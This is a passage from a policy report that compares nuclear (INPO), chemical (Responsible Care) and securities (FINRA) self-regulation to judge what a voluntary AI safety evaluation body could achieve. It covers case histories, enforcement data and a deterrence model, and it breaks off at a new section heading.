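Companies can set up an inspectorate faster than governments can negotiate one. US electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The US chemical industry adopted its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after public trust in it had collapsed during the 1980s, above all following the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Like SAFA, both schemes relied on company money and voluntary membership. But INPO's inspectors visit and grade every American nuclear power plant, while Responsible Care at first let chemical companies grade themselves.

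### Inspection by people who run other plants

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted strict government rules and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the rules. The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sets objectives above the legal minimum and leaves each utility to decide how to meet them. INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

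Each utility pays the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) according to the number of reactors it owns. INPO's board, mostly utility chief executives, approves the budget, so the inspected companies control their inspector. In 2010 the budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million each. A utility with one reactor, however, supplied only about 1% of the money and could do little damage by threatening to leave. INPO also matches industry salaries, which government agencies rarely can. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, including about 60 on long-term loan from the utilities.

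Around 2010, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Nobody inspected their own employer. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching maintenance and testing operators in a simulator. They took another week or two to write up and review their findings. The plant then had to set out what it would do about each problem.

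INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Every year its president read out the grades to the chief executives in a private room. Attendance was mandatory, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. In Claims Journal (2010), one of those executives, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, described the effect on his attention, saying he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about one coal plant.

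Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, also charges less to insure plants with good INPO grades. It covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its power. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. INPO says every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member.

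### Why the utilities accepted it

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of how this system came about. Utility executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power nationwide, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Rees called the result "communitarian" regulation, in which companies hold one another to shared standards. For example, a chief executive who heard that a competitor's plant was badly run might offer to lend it staff.

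Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power who admires INPO and has a low opinion of the NRC, gives more weight to the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident causes more damage than the owner's liability insurance covers, the act requires every other reactor owner to contribute. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact". But in 1979, when the utilities founded INPO, the charge was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small compared with the cost of losing a plant. Congress raised it to $63 million only in 1988. The utilities were probably motivated more by fear of what voters and regulators would do after a second accident.

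### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, tested INPO's power. INPO's inspectors had been reporting pervasive problems there since December 1984. A year later they listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs, and found workers reading unauthorised material on duty, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In January 1986 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chairman that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low" and predicted no improvement under the existing approach.

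More than a year later, on 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators had been seen asleep in the control room, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the NRC had acted on a tip and that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months.

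Victor Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that the NRC had issued the order after its investigators confirmed the information it received that March. Some later accounts say that INPO's concerns prompted the order, but the NRC's papers from the time don't support this. INPO had correctly identified the plant's problems and warned the person at the top, but the plant kept running until somebody told the government.

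INPO had more influence once the plant was shut, because Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's permission to restart. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote another severe letter about the plant's history. John Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC for the company and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". The company's president resigned on 3 February and other senior managers lost their jobs, which led executives across the industry to conclude that INPO could end careers.

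The NRC had also failed to fix Peach Bottom with the warnings and fines it issued between 1983 and 1986, which Murley (1988) described in *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*. In August 1988 the agency proposed a penalty of $1.25 million, then the largest in its history. The commissioners voted 3–0 to allow a restart in April 1989, after a two-year shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The lost output must have cost the company far more than the fine.

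How well a backstop works also depends on who runs it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the NRC for reacting far more mildly to sleeping at the same plant in 2007. The sleepers that time were security guards rather than reactor operators, which explains some of the difference.

### What the safety record shows

American plants have become much safer on most measures since INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns have fallen sharply, and workers' collective exposure to radiation has fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level. No American power reactor has had another meltdown. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) also cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power.

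It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes much of the industry's safety culture to tougher enforcement and to protesters who learned the engineering. Operators gained experience and some troubled plants closed, which raised average performance. From the 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies with several reactors bought more. Owners in those markets earned more when their plants ran without interruption. These changes would have reduced emergency shutdowns even if INPO had done nothing.

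Peach Bottom gives some evidence that INPO's inspectors could recognise a bad plant, but Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, shows what this kind of inspection can miss. An NRC team reviewed its management in the summer of 1984 in an inspection much like INPO's but less thorough. The plant later lost its feedwater system, which supplies water to carry away the reactor's heat, after a series of equipment failures and operator errors. The NRC had identified a weakness in that system in 1979 and recommended another pump, but the company was still studying alternatives when the system failed. According to GAO, the NRC then switched to inspections that follow a single safety system from design through testing. In 2002, workers at the same plant found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

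Nguyen and colleagues propose that an AI body should certify a developer's processes rather than its models. A company with good procedures can still make a dangerous product, and inspectors who check only the procedures will not discover the danger.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash, who has compared self-regulation programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people regard as unsafe or untrustworthy.

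The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so.

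*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways industry self-regulation can fail. Polluters may join because they most need a good reputation (adverse selection). Members may complete the paperwork but skip the expensive changes (moral hazard). Companies outside the scheme may benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for it (free riding). In Australia, *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar collective-action problems in the programme.

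### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could check because federal law had required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the association. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies. At any given time after the programme began, between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

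Adding up pounds of emissions would treat a pound of arsenic like a pound of rubbing alcohol. The researchers instead weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity:

$$E_{it}=\sum_c w_c\,e_{cit}$$

Here *e* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that plant *i* released in year *t*, and *w* is the chemical's weight. The weight is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that federal rules require a company to report. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A plant counted as improved if its emissions fell relative to those of similar plants from one year to the next.

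Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, which fits adverse selection. They were also larger and better known. The table shows how much faster members improved than non-members from 1990 to 1996. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

| What the researchers compared | Members' yearly improvement minus non-members' | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusted for size, sector and starting emissions | −0.045 | 0.014 |
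| Companies, each against its own record | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Plants, with the same adjustments | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Plants, each against its own record | −0.009 | 0.021 |

Both adjusted comparisons are statistically significant, though the company-level gap is only about a ninth of the normal spread in yearly improvement. The comparisons of a company or plant with its own record are not significant, and they rest on little data because only a few companies joined or left in those years. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that membership made companies worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better.

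The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could truthfully have claimed success. But the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1989 by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and by only about 2 among members. The researchers also consider that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing the two groups understates what it achieved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier.

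Later research on individual plants found no reduction in pollution from membership in the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members'.

In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes more favourably of the reformed programme, citing work showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about their products. That could happen even if the chemicals were no safer, so the share prices are poor evidence about safety. The auditors are paid by the companies, and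 they check management systems rather than set pollution limits.

### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

King and Lenox compared their results with Rees's account of INPO and identified three advantages of the nuclear industry. It had fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and it had the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also had inspectors who could tell a good plant from a bad one, and an insurer that charged worse plants more.

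AI companies clearly meet only the condition about numbers, and there may be too few of them to inspect one another. When INPO inspected one utility in 2010, it could borrow staff from 25 others. If SAFA inspected OpenAI the same way, it would borrow staff from Google and Anthropic, competitors that want to know how OpenAI trains its models. SAFA could instead hire all its own inspectors at industry salaries, but it would lose the benefit of having working engineers judge one another. INPO also covers every nuclear plant in the country, whereas SAFA's first round would reportedly leave out Meta.

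Competition among AI companies is a bigger difference. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, so Philadelphia Electric's neighbours could not take its customers when Peach Bottom closed. AI companies can quickly take one another's customers, and when export controls forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two weeks, its competitors could go on selling. A catastrophe caused by one company's model might well lead to rules for all of them, and the attack on Hugging Face raised the pressure on the whole industry. But a company's lesser failures can help its competitors, and no law requires Google to contribute to the damages if an OpenAI model hurts somebody.

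Mandatory insurance could supply some of the missing discipline. The law requires a reactor's owner to carry insurance, but an AI developer can release a model without it. If a law required developers to insure against catastrophic harm, insurers would want to see test results before setting a premium, and they might charge a developer more if it left SAFA. But they would have almost no history of claims to base the premium on, and might refuse to offer cover.

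The order against Fable 5 showed that the US government can take a model off the market when it wants to. But a company cannot easily predict when that will happen, and SAFA reportedly has no agreed way to refer a problem to the government. INPO, by contrast, meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC can close a plant whatever INPO thinks, although it doesn't supervise INPO in the way that the SEC supervises FINRA.

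Regulators may be tempted to do less when an industry inspectorate does well. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was making similar visits. The NRC's present chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. Several reactor startups have been reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors took part in INPO's scheme for suppliers. TerraPower has since joined INPO itself, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. If the NRC relies on INPO to inspect, and new companies don't join, nobody will inspect their reactors as closely as the older plants.

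### Reports the public cannot read

INPO does not publish its grades or its reports on individual plants. It told GAO that publication would make utilities less candid, and that a company worried about its reputation would aim to meet requirements instead of trying to excel. This is plausible, and inspectors learn more from operators who admit to near misses than from those who follow legal advice about what to disclose. But INPO has never published its reports, so nobody knows how much candour it would lose by doing so.

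INPO's secrecy has limited how the NRC can use its reports and what the public learns. NRC inspectors at each plant must read the reports, but under the procedures GAO reviewed they could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO also confidentially warns utilities about faults that might affect several plants. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public notice because INPO had already told the industry. In one case, INPO told every utility about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but people living nearby had to piece the problem together from the reports that each owner files with the NRC. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO has already warned the industry.

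INPO can keep its findings secret because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own. SAFA would have no such regulator alongside it if it started without the government, so outsiders would have to trust that it was strict. It could publish the share of models that failed without naming them, much as outsiders know that 10 to 15% of nuclear sites got a 3 or 4. But with only three founding companies, readers would soon guess which model had failed, so the companies might prefer that SAFA publish nothing.

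## FINRA: a self-regulator under a government agency

FINRA discloses more about brokerage firms than the IAEA does about nuclear plants. It publishes disciplinary decisions, and anyone can look up a broker's record on its free website, BrokerCheck. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing in securities with the public, because federal law requires membership. Hassabis took FINRA as his model, and US officials considered putting an AI version under the SEC before their plan stalled. The law gives FINRA real power over the firms that fund it, but neither the law nor the SEC has always made FINRA use that power.

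### How Congress made membership compulsory

Congress created the SEC in 1934 to police the securities markets. Thousands of dealers traded outside the stock exchanges, and the agency had too few staff to watch them. So in 1938 the Maloney Act amended the Securities Exchange Act, adding a section, 15A, that let dealers form an association to police themselves under the SEC's supervision. The association had to have rules against fraud, fair disciplinary procedures and the capacity to enforce both its own rules and federal securities law. Dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

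Membership was officially voluntary at first, but NASD could stop its members from giving nonmembers the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had trouble competing. From 1965 the SEC directly regulated these firms. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 and required nearly all firms that deal with the public to join, with an exception for some that trade only on an exchange they belong to.

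FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most of the important ones need the SEC's approval. Fee changes usually take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, hear appeals from people FINRA has punished, and censure FINRA or revoke its registration if it fails to enforce the law. But the government "plays no role in funding FINRA or choosing its leadership", according to a federal appeals court opinion that FindLaw published as *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*.

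### Money, staff and the board

FINRA had operating revenue of $1,663 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on firms' trading, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for services such as qualification exams and reviews of share offerings, and 17% came from contracts, mostly to do regulatory work for exchanges. Expenses were $1,716 million, about two-thirds of them for staff. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of the year, 500 fewer than a year earlier, and oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

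Member firms would struggle to put financial pressure on FINRA. They cannot leave without giving up most of their business, and there are far more of them than the three companies planning SAFA. FINRA also has $2.3 billion in reserves, enough to cover about 16 months of spending. Most of that money came from selling its stake in Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that NASD built.

Even with the reserves, some doubt remains about whose interests come first. In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, almost twice the $77.6 million FINRA reported in fines. Returning money was defensible, because FINRA is a non-profit that aims to break even and it had collected more fees from trading than it expected. But the board could have spent the money on more examinations in a year when FINRA's staff shrank.

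FINRA does not use fines to fund its ordinary operations or consider them when it sets pay, which removes an obvious reason to fine firms for the income. With board approval, it can spend fines on investor education, training, one-off projects or rebuilding depleted reserves.

At full strength, the board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. The board fills the other industry seats and all the public ones. Public governors may not have material business ties to a brokerage firm, so the industry cannot simply outvote everyone else, but investors have no vote on who represents the public.

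### One case from examination to court

In 2015 FINRA carried out a routine examination of CSSC Brokerage Services, a small firm in Troy, Michigan. Customers had also complained about investments in its parent company, which Eric Smith founded, ran and mostly owned. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024), the parent company was short of money, and Smith sold notes to investors to raise some. He told them that a project to create a bank was "in the final stages" and had already earned his company half of a $1 million fee. In fact nobody had applied for a charter or secured financing for the bank. He also didn't tell them that the company owed earlier investors hundreds of thousands of dollars in principal. Four people bought $130,000 of the notes.

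FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in August 2017. After an eight-day hearing, a FINRA panel found in January 2019 that Smith and the firm had "knowingly made misrepresentations" (FINRA, *Department of Enforcement v. CSSC Brokerage Services, Inc*, 2019). The panel barred Smith from working with any member firm, ordered him and the firm to repay the investors, and fined the firm $120,000. Smith appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes members from inside and outside the industry. He argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered. FINRA (2020) rejected the argument and upheld the bar.

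Smith took the case to the SEC in October 2020. The SEC received the last written argument in March 2021, reviewed the record itself, and upheld FINRA on every point in August 2024. Smith then appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He no longer disputed the fraud, but argued that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026), the court ruled against him on 27 March 2026. The Exchange Act covers anyone who controls a member firm, whether or not that person is registered.

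Smith had also claimed a right to a jury trial. The court could not decide that claim because he had not raised it with the SEC, but the majority said in an amended opinion in June that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). The court later declined a full rehearing (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to take up FINRA's disciplinary system, arguing, as Smith had, that it was "futile" to raise constitutional objections with the SEC first (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

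Smith had three levels of review outside the original panel, two of them independent of FINRA, but the process took nearly 11 years from the examination to the court's ruling. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes a similar delay, with ten years of proceedings against Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, over sanctions of just over $70,000. The alliance is not neutral, since it wants the courts to end the system, but the SEC's dates in Smith's case support its complaint about delay.

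FINRA also needs the SEC to collect the payments it orders, because the SEC can ask a federal court to enforce those orders and FINRA cannot.

### NASD and the missing prices

In the early 1990s NASD both ran Nasdaq and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted most share prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). The finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares with 100 similar ones on two other exchanges. For 70 of the Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to a 25-cent gap, compared with $125 to a 12.5-cent gap.

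Dealers on the other exchanges used all the eighths, so chance was an unlikely explanation. After newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several leading shares suddenly began quoting odd eighths, and the gaps narrowed sharply. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms, which settled in 1996. The firms later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

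In August 1996 the SEC reported that NASD had known enough by 1990 to investigate the practice but had not done so properly. Dealers had too much influence over NASD's committees and its disciplinary process. The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards.

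NASD had statutory powers and SEC supervision throughout this failure. The SEC could force changes on it, but only after two outsiders had found the problem in trading data. Outsiders would usually have no comparable public data to check SAFA.

Doubts about their authority have also held back FINRA's staff. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that it had received repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions. Staff were unsure whether the bank certificates he sold counted as securities, which limited what they thought they could investigate. An AI evaluator with authority only over public releases could face the same problem if it received a tip about a company's internal use of a model.

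### Is FINRA too lenient?

The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and the 2025 figures from its annual report. The earlier fines include disgorgement, the surrender of profits from misconduct, so the 2025 total may not be directly comparable.

| Year | Fines ($ million) | Restitution ordered ($ million) | Firms expelled | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 |
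| 2021 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 |
| 2023 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 |
| 2025 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 1 | 187 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or roughly one in a thousand each year. That count leaves out firms that quit while facing discipline, such as CSSC Brokerage, which ended its registration in 2018 before the panel ruled. The number of formal cases has been falling. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026).

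FINRA replies that formal cases are only part of its work, since it resolves many investigations informally or finds no need to act. In 2025 it conducted 970 routine examinations and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern, and it referred 1,729 cases to other authorities. These figures show that the charge that FINRA does little is wrong, but not whether it goes easy on the firms it catches, as is also charged.

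Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made that second charge. As Kahn reports, she says FINRA favours the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, whose criticism deserves particular weight because he once ran FINRA's enforcement department, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

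In 2022, FINRA removed the upper limit on recommended fines for the most serious violations by medium and large firms. It had already fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million in 2021, the largest fine in FINRA's history, but that was only about 3% of Robinhood's revenue for the year.

FINRA's newer power to label high-risk firms "restricted" has had a more ambiguous result. The label warns investors, and FINRA can also require the firm to set money aside for possible claims. According to Kahn, the consultancy SLCG found that FINRA had labelled no firms in the first year. SLCG used public records of customer complaints, regulatory cases and brokers who had come from expelled firms to identify at least 13 firms that it thought should have had the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers.

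Under FINRA's rule, a firm that meets the danger criteria can first argue its case in a confidential consultation, and it gets one chance to cut staff so that it no longer meets them. Because the consultations are confidential, outsiders would not be able to tell whether an empty list meant that the threat had worked or that FINRA had been too lenient.

Not all of FINRA's critics want it to be tougher. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026) summarises an external review of FINRA's enforcement programme, which recommended making its processes more consistent, transparent and efficient.

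### What researchers found about brokers and arbitration

BrokerCheck lets researchers study the people FINRA oversees. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used its records on about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. People with such a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have worse misconduct records.

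The researchers counted some settled complaints as misconduct, though a firm may settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. They also could not count unreported misconduct. Neither problem easily explains why past offenders were so much more likely to offend again. This suggests that publishing a bad record is not enough if other firms are willing to hire the person. In 2021 FINRA introduced rules under which a firm may need FINRA's approval before giving certain roles to people with serious recent records.

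Most customers must take disputes with their brokers to FINRA's arbitration service instead of court. FINRA gives both sides a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Egan, Matvos and Seru used about two decades of cases to compare the chosen arbitrators with others on the same lists. Arbitrators with a history of decisions favourable to the industry were about 40% more likely to be chosen. Brokerage firms go through many arbitrations and learn how different arbitrators decide, while a customer may go through only one.

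Arbitrators earn fees only when the parties choose them, so they also have a reason not to upset the side that will appear in future cases. The researchers used a model of this process to estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise customers' awards by about $60,000 on average. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how arbitrators compete for work. The comparison within each list is stronger evidence because the original selection was random. An AI company that used several evaluators could likewise learn which was the most lenient.

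Arbitrators can also delete complaints from a broker's public record. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had obtained a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. Arbitrators had evidently been removing information that investors could have used. Since 2023, FINRA has required unanimous approval from three specially trained, randomly selected arbitrators for many of these requests.

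### Alpine Securities and government review

The case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, limits how far FINRA can punish a firm by itself. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to stop, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In April 2023, while that appeal was pending, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel the firm, alleging that it had broken the order more than 35,000 times.

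Alpine had already sued, claiming that Congress could not give a private organisation this much government power. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm would probably go out of business before the SEC heard its appeal, which would leave a private body with the final say in practice. The ruling protected Alpine only while the lawsuit continued, and it left FINRA's wider disciplinary system in place.

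FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC can review such an expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and in 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control and that she lacked jurisdiction over one of the eight claims. AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality* reports that, in the original disciplinary case, FINRA's appeals council upheld the expulsion but cut the restitution to about $803,000.

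FINRA's defence in these cases relies on the SEC's supervision. In Smith's case it told the court that it acts "subordinately" to the agency, and Smith then dropped his claim that Congress had given a private body too much power. The New Civil Liberties Alliance says this supervision is mostly a fiction, because the SEC's commissioners usually know nothing about an investigation during it. They can still reverse the result, but as Smith found, that may take years.

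The ruling on Alpine would not stop a voluntary AI body from expelling a member, because the company could keep selling its models. But if Congress let a private body ban models from the market, courts might insist on government review before a ban took effect. A review as slow as Smith's would last longer than the model stayed on the market. An AI law would need to provide for a decision within days or keep a dangerous model off the market during the review.

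### When a penalty deters

Bennett's complaint about fines has a simple mathematical form, which the economist Gary Becker developed in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

$$p\times F>G$$

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a brokerage saves $4 million by employing too few people to check for money laundering. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught and the fine is $10 million, the expected fine is $2 million, so the firm can expect to gain $2 million by cheating. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $20 million, or the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 40%. Delay weakens the penalty further, since at 8% interest, a $10 million fine paid nine years later costs the firm only about $5 million in today's money.

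The threat of expulsion can make cheating unprofitable even if FINRA rarely expels firms. If the brokerage is worth $500 million and cheating carries a 1% chance of expulsion, the expected loss from expulsion is $5 million. Adding the expected fine of $2 million brings the total to $7 million, which exceeds the $4 million gain from cheating. The threat works only because an expelled firm loses its business.

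Suppose an AI company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model just before release. Repairing it would take 30 days, at $10 million a day in lost sales, for a total of $300 million. If the company hides the flaw, an outside evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it. If the evaluator finds the flaw and publishes it, the company would lose $100 million from bad publicity but could still release the model. The expected penalty is therefore $60 million, far less than the cost of the delay. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the company. A regulator that could block the release for 90 days could impose a loss of $900 million, for an expected penalty of $540 million.

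A voluntary body could write a fine of $1 billion into its charter, but a member might quit instead of paying. If quitting would cost the company $200 million in lost customers and reputation, it would quit rather than pay a larger fine. Even an evaluator certain to find the flaw could not deter the company, because the most it could lose is $200 million, less than the $300 million it would save.

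All these figures are invented. Real executives may also fix a dangerous model because they don't want to hurt anyone. The formula works better for stockbroking than for catastrophes, because Smith could in principle repay his four investors, but no AI company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. For risks of that size, a regulator has to be able to block a model's release.

### What a voluntary AI body would lack

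The table lists the powers and safeguards that FINRA owes to the Exchange Act and that a purely voluntary AI body would not have.

| FINRA, under the Exchange Act | A purely voluntary AI body |
|---|---|
| Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public must join | Companies join if they want to |
| It can discipline people who control a member firm, even if they never registered | It can discipline only those who have agreed to its rules |
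| Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public | An expelled company can keep selling its models |
| The SEC can ask a court to enforce its penalties | It could sue only for breach of contract |
| It has a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the SEC can punish it for failing | Its duties are whatever its charter says |
| The SEC reviews its rules and fees | Its members or board decide |
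| People it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | Appeals go wherever the contract says |

Congress could give an AI body these powers without using the SEC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulatory organisation for the futures industry, and in 2020 Congress created one for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission. These examples count against Kahn's description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over self-regulatory organisations.

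A contract could give an AI evaluator some of the access FINRA has. FINRA's rules require member firms and their staff to hand over records and answer questions, and FINRA can bar people who refuse. AI companies could promise the same cooperation, but a company that broke the promise would risk only its membership and a lawsuit.

Courts have also given FINRA immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work, because the government would otherwise have to do that work itself. A voluntary AI body probably could not count on that protection. If it announced that a model had failed its evaluation, a company with far more money might sue it for defamation.

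## Auditors and rating agencies paid by those they judge

A company that dislikes its auditor can usually hire another, whereas a brokerage firm fined by FINRA cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. In most markets for outside inspection, the inspected company picks the inspector, agrees on the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. AI evaluation would work the same way if SAFA only accredited auditors and left developers to hire them.

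### The fee inequality

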